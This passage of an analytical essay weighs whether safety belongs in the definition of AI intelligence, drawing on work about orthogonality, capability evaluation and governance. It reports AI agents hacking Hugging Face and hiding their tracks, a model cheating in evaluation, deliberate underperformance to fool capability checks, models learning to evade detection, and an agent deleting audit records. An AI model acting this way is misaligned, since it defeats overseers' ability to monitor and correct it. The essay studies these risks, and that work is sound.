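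A beneficial machine might still break a governed constraint, just as an agent that shares its rule-makers' values might. Different people's objectives also conflict, as the manager's and the tax authority's do.

The fourth premise is the weak step. Medicine aims at health, but pharmacologists don't define a drug's potency by whether it makes anyone healthier, and even a poison can be potent. Russell also separates the two ideas, calling the first kind of machine "intelligent" and the second kind "beneficial". He wants researchers to build different machines, which they can do without redefining "intelligent".

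Russell's comparison with civil engineering also supports the premise. Civil engineers don't talk about building "bridges that don't fall down", because staying up is part of what they mean by a bridge. AI researchers could likewise take it for granted that an AI system stays within its limits. But a bridge is a product, whereas intelligence is a property, like the strength of a steel beam, which engineers can rate without knowing what anyone will build with it. The comparison therefore supports including constraints in the definition of a finished AI system, and perhaps of AGI if that term means a product ready for general work, but gives little support to including them in the definition of intelligence.

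### Whether capability and safety can grow together

Russell's aim would be less attractive if every gain in safety made a system less capable. Yang and colleagues propose that the two should grow together. Their AI-45° Law is named after the 45-degree line that a system follows on a graph of safety against capability when it improves equally in both. Below that line, where capability is far ahead of safety, they place a "red line" for catastrophic risks and a "yellow line" for early warning. Systems beyond the yellow line would need stricter testing.

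Although it is called a law, the proposal is a design goal. Yang and colleagues call it a guiding principle, allow some deviation from it, and say that current AI is far from following it. The proposal also doesn't define intelligence. Its graph has separate axes for capability and safety, which requires a separate measure of each, so it fits separate definitions better than a joint one.

The angle also depends on the tests. If a model's capability score rises from 60 to 70 and its safety score rises from 80 to 90, the angle is 45 degrees. On a harder safety test, the same improvement might raise the safety score only from 40 to 45, which would make the angle about 27 degrees. People therefore have to agree on the scales before "the same rate" has a definite meaning.

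Shanghai AI Lab (2025), in *SafeWork-R1*, tried to put the principle into practice. The lab took Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an existing model that handles text and images, and trained it further in four stages:

- **Worked examples:** The model learned to reason at length by imitating examples.
- **Combined rewards:** Reinforcement learning rewarded safety, good values, knowledge and general ability together.
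- **Shorter reasoning:** More reinforcement learning discouraged the model from overthinking. The lab believes that efficient reasoning also improves safety.
- **Search:** The model learned to look things up and to use its own knowledge to filter out unreliable information.

Other trained models, called verifiers, supplied some of the rewards. To train the safety verifier, people sorted answers into six categories, including "unnecessary refusal". The lab also added 20,000 ordinary, harmless requests to the training data. This helps prevent a model from getting a high safety score by doing nothing, as the idle server agent did. The safety verifier was correct about 86% of the time on the lab's own test, compared with 78% for GPT-4.1, the best of the other models.

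The resulting model, SafeWork-R1, improved on the original by an average of 46.54% on safety tests and 13.45% on seven general tests. It scored 92.0% on MM-SafetyBench and 65.3% on FLAMES, both safety tests, and 70.9% on MMMU, a general test with text and images. It also beat GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, two leading models of mid-2025, on safety. The lab reports that capability and safety also rose together in three other models trained with the same method.

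These results are good evidence that a developer can improve safety and capability at once, at least starting from models like these. But the worked examples and the rewards for general ability could account for the rise in capability, and the model might have become even more capable without the safety rewards. Testing this would require comparing the model with a copy that got the same amount of training but no rewards for safety, rather than with the original model.

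The comparison with GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 is weaker because those models come from other developers and differ in size and training data. The lab also chose the risk categories for the verifier's training data to be consistent with the tests, so some of SafeWork-R1's lead may come from preparation for the kinds of questions in the tests.

The examples also involve a different kind of safety from following a company's rules. In one, a user asks how to improve their balance while snowboarding and attaches a picture of someone doing a trick in a city. SafeWork-R1 gives the advice and adds a warning about riding in urban areas. This shows that the model detects hazards, but an agent could do that well and still delete the audit records when a deadline approached. *SafeWork-R1* demonstrates a training method with a design goal but does not propose a definition of intelligence.

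### Safety as a capability and as a code of conduct

*ADEPTS* comes closer to a joint definition, because D'Oro and colleagues list safety as one of an agent's six capabilities. The others are carrying out tasks, clarifying what the user wants, keeping track of the situation, adapting to the user, and being open about its reasoning and actions. They describe a safe agent as one that prevents harm to people, data and property.

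The list puts respecting permissions and the designer's constraints under carrying out a task, and preventing harm to people under safety. This is close to the division between limits that belong to the task and limits that protect others, which was a problem for the argument from tasks.

D'Oro and colleagues rate each capability on its own scales, so an agent could rate at the top level for handling complex tasks but at a low level for resisting misuse. They also warn that better safety guarantees might make an agent worse at carrying out tasks. Calling safety a capability therefore doesn't merge it with the others. The framework is a design goal based on what users need from an agent, and it doesn't define intelligence.

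Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, puts safety before capability. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model should fail at a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the draft also requires Microsoft's AI never to resist correction or shutdown, and to treat any violation of the code as a failure.

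A count of clean successes treats every violation as a failure. Microsoft's code is also a clear case of governed constraints, because the company writes the rules and can change them. It asked for public comments over six weeks, including on open questions such as how its AI should deal with someone in a sensitive state.

*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft code meant to guide development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said the company would use the code to train its models, so there are no results yet on whether models trained on it follow it.

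Suleyman called the matter urgent because of a July 2026 attack in which roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. BNN Bloomberg reports that the agents sometimes tried to cover their tracks. Counting violations as failures can't affect a score if nobody finds the violations.

The code sets a design goal and doesn't redefine intelligence. Ranking control above capability makes sense only if the two are different things. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* does include limits in a definition. It describes "humanist superintelligence" as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people and stays "within limits". But the limits come from the word "humanist", so a system that ignored them could still be a superintelligence, though not a humanist one.

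## Arguments for keeping capability and safety separate

Supporters of separate definitions argue that counting rule-keeping as part of intelligence hides differences in capability. Suppose a company's security team has to decide how closely to guard the server where a new agent will work. The team needs to know what the agent could do to the company's audit records if it ignored the rules. They couldn't learn this from a joint score, because an agent that can get past every protection but constantly breaks rules would score low, and so would an agent that can barely list the files in a folder.

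### Predicting who wins a conflict

1. People measure intelligence partly to predict who would get their way if an agent's goals conflicted with theirs.
2. The outcome of such a conflict depends on what each side can do, whether or not it follows rules.
3. A joint score falls when an agent breaks rules, even if the agent can do just as much as before.
4. A joint score can therefore make a dangerous agent look unintelligent.
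5. The definition of intelligence should therefore leave constraints out.

Everitt, Lea and Hutter give the main support for the second premise in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). They write that Legg and Hutter's definition "measures what matters for control". They expect that when two agents of very different intelligence have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one will usually succeed. This is why they worry about an AGI whose goals differ from ours.

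The ten server jobs illustrate the third premise. Agent I, which does nothing, has no clean successes. Suppose a new agent, P (powerful), finishes all ten jobs but deletes audit records in every one. It has no clean successes either, so a team that saw only this score couldn't tell the two agents apart. If the team saw separate rates for finishing jobs and breaking the rule, it would know that P does both every time.

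A tester could publish the completion rate next to the joint score. That would solve the team's problem, but the team would then be using only the completion rate.

The second premise doesn't fit universal intelligence as well as Everitt and colleagues suggest. If the reward represents what the company wants, a version of AIXI that minimises reward would be the company's worst opponent and also the least intelligent agent on the scale. A specialised hacking program could also beat the company's defences despite having a low score, as Deep Blue would. The argument therefore supports measuring ability separately from goals, which universal intelligence doesn't fully do.

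### Whether any level of intelligence can go with any goal

The orthogonality thesis is the best-known reason for separating intelligence from good conduct. The argument runs as follows:

1. Almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal.
2. Some possible agents are therefore highly intelligent and have goals that lead them to break rules.
3. Under a joint definition, no such agent could be fully intelligent.
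4. The joint definition is therefore wrong.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states the thesis that intelligence and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He also writes that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an agent that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

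Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and deliberately leaves out richer ideas of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but says the man could still plan superbly and so be highly intelligent.

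A joint definition doesn't refute this thesis, because it uses "intelligence" to mean something else. The skilled rule-breaker that Bostrom describes is still just as possible, and people would need a new word for its skill. The thesis doesn't refute the joint definition either, because the fourth step follows only if we already accept that intelligence means skill at planning, which is what the two sides disagree about.

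To refute the case for separating capability from safety, a critic would have to show that great skill at planning leads agents to keep rules. Some philosophers think that there are objective moral facts and that anyone who fully understands them will act on them. Bostrom answers that a superb planner might lack whatever faculty this understanding requires. Moral understanding also wouldn't be enough for governed constraints, because it wouldn't tell an agent whether the tax authority requires a company to keep records for five years or seven.

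The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people use this modest claim to support a much stronger one and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. Capability and safety might usually go together in the agents that developers build, but that alone would be a poor reason to define them together. Doctors measure height and weight separately even though taller people tend to be heavier.

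### Two senses of intelligence in one argument

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that careless use of the word "intelligence" has already spoiled an important argument. They reconstruct the usual case for thinking that AI could wipe out humanity:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
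3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk.

They accept both premises but think the first is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is only the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. If so, "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon also argue that the argument still fails if "intelligence" has the same meaning throughout. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. Programs already play Go far better than any human, and they threaten nobody because they deal only with the board. A Go program would become dangerous only if it could think more widely and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. But then it should also be able to ask whether winning is worth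 it. They see no good reason why such a program could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but couldn't recognise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful. Humans sometimes reflect on their goals and change them, so we would expect a superintelligence to do the same. Müller and Cannon add that purely instrumental AI could still do very serious damage.

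In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go program could consider whether killing everyone would be bad. But if its only goal is to win, it would take "bad" to mean "leads to fewer wins" and conclude that killing everyone isn't bad in itself.

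Reflecting on a goal is also different from changing it. Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI changes its goal, and promises it 10^17 paperclips if it does. The first AI then switches because that leads to more paperclips.

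Häggström's reply works well for an agent with one fixed goal by which it judges everything else. Agents trained on human writing may not have such a goal, and Häggström doubts that humans do. The reply also leaves some questions open if there are objective moral truths.

Even if Müller and Cannon are right, general intelligence in their sense doesn't include keeping rules. An agent that reflects on the rule about audit records might decide it is pointless. Their complaint about shifting meanings is also a warning for supporters of joint definitions, who would add a third meaning. For example, the security team might reason that an agent breaks many rules and so isn't very intelligent, that unintelligent agents can't get past write protection, and that the records are therefore safe. The first step uses "intelligent" in the joint sense and the second in the instrumental sense.

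### Abilities that an agent doesn't use

1. An agent may be able to do something that it never does.
2. A new instruction, or the removal of a safeguard, can lead the agent to use this ability.
3. A score based on how the agent behaves under its present rules can miss the ability.
4. People therefore need a definition of capability that covers what the agent could do.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer such a definition. They illustrate the problem with Kevin, who has to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may fail because the room is dark, even though he still has the ability. If he succeeds because he has memorised the label of every vase in the test, his success isn't evidence that he can detect forgeries.

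Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". More exactly, there must be some background conditions in which outputs best explained as directed at the task reliably succeed across a range of test questions. These conditions include the prompt and any filters around the model. "Trying" in this sense doesn't require the model to have a will.

Testers can check whether a model is trying to answer a question by changing the question. Suppose a model answers 57 to 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when they replace 23 with 24 and stay the same when they write "plus" instead of "+". A model instructed to answer 57 to every question would fail the first check, so the testers would discard its answer even though 57 is correct.

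Under this procedure, a refusal doesn't count as a failure. Suppose testers ask an agent 100 times to get past the write protection on a practice copy of the audit records. It refuses 80 times and tries 20 times, succeeding in 18. Its success rate is 18% over all the runs but 90% over those it tried. The company should look at the 90% if it worries that someone could talk the agent out of refusing.

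Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence gets weaker as testers discard more outputs. METR had this problem when it discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts.

An agent could also fool the check by failing on purpose. Suppose it always gives an answer that is one too high, so it says 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34. Its answers change exactly when they should, so it appears to be trying to add and failing. A tester who noticed the pattern would find a better explanation, but the check alone wouldn't reveal it. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour can never settle what a model is trying to do, and suggest that testers may also have to examine its internal workings.

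Testers can look for hidden abilities more directly if they remove the safeguards. OpenAI gave METR two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, the final version and a "railfree" version without safeguards. If only the filters around the model differ, Harding and Sharadin would count the two versions as one model under different background conditions. If OpenAI also changed the model's parameters (the numbers set during training), Harding and Sharadin would count the versions as two models. The results for one would then be only indirect evidence about the other.

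METR concentrated on capability rather than alignment because it thinks the limited capability of current models does more than their alignment to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. It expects alignment to matter more as models improve. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. A joint score for capability and safety would then rise even if the models had only become better at hiding what they do.

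A supporter of a joint definition can accept all this, test for dangerous abilities separately, and still reserve the word "intelligence" for the joint score. The argument shows that people need a separate measure of capability, whatever they call it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro's lost hacking skill

Developers can make a model less dangerous by training it to refuse harmful requests or by making it less able to carry them out. The Chinese company Moonshot AI chose the second method for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

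Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights (its parameters). Anyone with the weights can run the model without outside filters and train it not to refuse. Restoring a missing ability is harder than removing a refusal, so this method makes particular sense for a model that anyone can download.

The reduction was modest. The model failed 19% of the time, when it would otherwise have failed 9.5% of the time, but its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored only 33%. Maier (2026) adds in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If the base still contains knowledge about hacking, further training might restore some of the lost skill.

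Capability tests can show whether a model has lost a skill or only refuses to use it. If a model only refuses to hack, its hacking score should go back up when testers remove the safeguards, but if it has lost the skill, the score should stay low. A joint score that counts only permitted work might be the same in both cases. It might also fail to show that losing knowledge of attacks may make a model worse at finding weaknesses for the company to fix.

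Government agencies assessed capability and safety separately when they tested Kimi K3. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that they compared it with American models whose safeguards had been switched off. In 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average. The agencies also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A single score would have obscured that Kimi K3 was both less capable than the strongest models and poorly restrained.

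### Rules that change overnight

1. An agent's intelligence changes only when the agent changes.
2. Rules differ between countries and can change overnight while the agent stays the same.
3. Under a joint definition, the agent's intelligence would therefore differ between countries and could change overnight.
4. A joint definition is therefore not a definition of intelligence.

Suppose an agent deletes audit records once they are six years old. It complies in a country that requires companies to keep them for five years, but not in one that requires seven. If the first country raises its requirement to seven years, the agent's joint score for capability and safety falls even though the agent hasn't changed.

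The natural reply is that existing measures of intelligence are relative too. Universal intelligence depends on the reference machine, and Majumdar's definition depends on the distribution of tasks. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, compares the intelligence of two systems only within one domain, giving both the same knowledge and computing budget and using tasks from an agreed distribution. On all of these measures, changing these choices can reverse a ranking even when the agents stay the same.

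In one respect, the relativity is of the same kind. "Clean successes under the seven-year rule" is a fixed quantity, like a score on a fixed reference machine. It doesn't change at midnight, though the company then starts to care about a different quantity. Which quantity matters also depends on the task. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a model that will mostly judge whether reviews of romantic comedies are positive. A good test for that job should contain many such reviews, but it could be a poor test for another job.

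An agent that falls in the ranking when a test puts more weight on mathematics has less of a skill that now matters more. But if the law changes from requiring records to be kept for five years to requiring seven, an agent that keeps them for six falls in the ranking even though the job requires hardly any new skill, since it could keep them for seven just as easily. Changing the reference machine can also reverse a ranking for reasons unrelated to skill, but Leike and Hutter treat that as a problem with universal intelligence, so it is a weak justification for building the same problem into another definition.

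Ordinary language also counts against the reply. If parliament changes a law without a man knowing, he can stop being law-abiding, but we wouldn't say that the change made him less intelligent.

Testers could avoid most of the problem by testing the agent under many rules and telling it which one is in force. Suppose half the test jobs have a five-year rule and half have a seven-year rule. The six-year agent complies in half of them. An agent that reads and follows the rule complies in all of them, and neither score changes when a country amends its law. This version measures how well an agent adapts to rules, which is closer to what people mean by intelligence. But someone would still have to choose the range of rules, and the company couldn't tell from the average whether the six-year agent complies where it will work.

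### Safety as a property of context

The previous argument assumed that we can at least tell whether an agent is safe under a given rule. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that we often can't tell by examining the model alone. One can build an argument for separate definitions on their claim:

1. The same output can be harmless in one context and harmful in another.
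2. The model often can't see the context.
3. A measurement of the model alone therefore can't establish that it is safe.
4. Intelligence is a property of the model alone.
5. Safety therefore doesn't belong in the definition of intelligence.

Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords or opening dangerous files. The email may contain only a deadline reminder and a request to click a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which is not in the model's input. A model could reliably avoid writing such emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, a model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories for someone who planned to present them misleadingly.

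Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. Their claim is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system. The two positions are similar, since Narayanan and Kapoor also consider it useful to train models to refuse some requests.

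The case for separating capability and safety is persuasive for misuse, but a joint definition requires only that the agent comply with the constraints in force. An agent that writes an ordinary reminder for a criminal may have followed every rule it could apply. A rule against deleting audit records is different, because the agent has read it and can usually see which folder it is about to delete.

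The fourth premise is also doubtful. A model's performance depends on its prompt and tools. For example, a model without access to the server can't free any disk space. Context affects both capability and safety, so it can't be the reason to keep them separate. The company therefore shouldn't assume that a capability or safety score will hold in a setting very different from the test.

### What an agent tries to do and how well it does it

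Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, separates an AI's intent from its competence. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he defined an intent-aligned AI as one that "is trying to do what you want it to do". How well it succeeds is a matter of competence. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he compared an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. An assistant who learns more about the person they are helping becomes more useful but no more aligned.

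Separating capability from safety helps explain why an agent broke a rule. Suppose one agent deletes audit records because it mistakes them for temporary files, and another deletes them because doing so is the quickest way to free space. Their clean success rates may be identical, but better folder labels would help the first agent and would not change the second's motives.

Critics of the split argue that a well-meant mistake can be as disastrous as a hostile act, so alignment in this sense isn't enough for safety. They also argue that the split makes some important problems seem less urgent by placing them under competence, such as helping people to understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. Christiano intended the narrower meaning because he wanted a name for the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing, which he considers more urgent than the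 others and likely to need different methods.

A further objection is that the boundary is unclear. Suppose an agent studies the company's past decisions, wrongly concludes that the company cares only about free space, and deletes the records very efficiently. One could say that the agent is trying to do what the company wants but is mistaken about what that is, or that it is pursuing a different goal, and its log might be the same either way.

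Separate definitions don't have to depend on this boundary, because the company can measure how often an agent breaks rules without determining why. But the safety score will then include violations caused by ignorance, so a lack of ability can lower both the capability and safety scores. This may have happened in the aircraft tests.

### Intelligence, knowledge and control as three factors

Luuk goes further than a split into two and represents an agent's real-world impact, or competence, as

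IKC + KC + C

I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge that the agent can use, and C is control over the world, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term represents what an agent achieves by discovering new things, the second what it achieves with existing know-how, and the third what it can do through access or authority alone. Luuk concludes that people who want to make AI safer should restrict control and knowledge before limiting intelligence.

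For example, if I = 0.8, K = 0.5 and C = 0.5, the total is 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.95. Halving intelligence lowers the total to 0.85, while halving control lowers it to 0.475. But C appears in every term, so halving it always halves the total, and much of what Luuk wants to show is already built into the formula. Luuk supports the formula with plausibility arguments. Two of these are that Archimedes couldn't have discovered relativity without the knowledge that later scientists built up, and that rulers of ordinary ability have done enormous harm because they controlled a state.

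Luuk also ran simulations in which agents searched for useful discoveries by testing ideas. An agent with intelligence β picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the ideas is useful, its chance of picking a useful one is

β + (1 − β)r

An agent with β = 0.9 can find useful ideas at most nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1. In the simulations, it finished 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast. In a digital setting, its advantage fell from 8.6 to 2.8 times when Luuk added ten steps that required slow authorisation.

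Luuk infers that such checkpoints slow intelligent agents disproportionately. That is true in relative terms, but any fixed delay has this effect. If one agent needs 10 days and another needs 86, adding 40 days to both reduces the faster one's advantage from 8.6 times to about 2.5 times. The simulations also assume that every test takes equally long, however intelligent the agent is, so a more intelligent agent can't invent a quicker test. Luuk accepts that the simulations illustrate the framework's consequences and don't represent real AI systems.

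The three factors also affect one another, because an intelligent agent may be able to gain control that nobody gave it. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did something like this. Luuk recognises that events can move quickly in purely digital settings and recommends checks that require a physical key or approval from several people. Luuk also concedes that if every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence will find, restricting control will eventually fail and only alignment can help.

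The main difficulty for the security team is that Luuk defines control as the set of actions that are "permitted and executable" by the agent. Suppose the company has forbidden the agent to delete the audit records but has left the folder unprotected. If "permitted" refers to the company's rule, deletion isn't part of the agent's control, although the agent could do it at any moment. If it refers only to the computer's access settings, deletion is part of the agent's control despite the rule. The team needs to know both what the rule forbids and what the agent can do anyway.

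The formula also has no factor for propensity. Luuk assumes that someone or something will misuse the system and asks how quickly harm could follow. Two agents with the same intelligence, knowledge and control therefore get the same total, even if one always leaves the unprotected folder alone and the other empties it whenever the disk is full.
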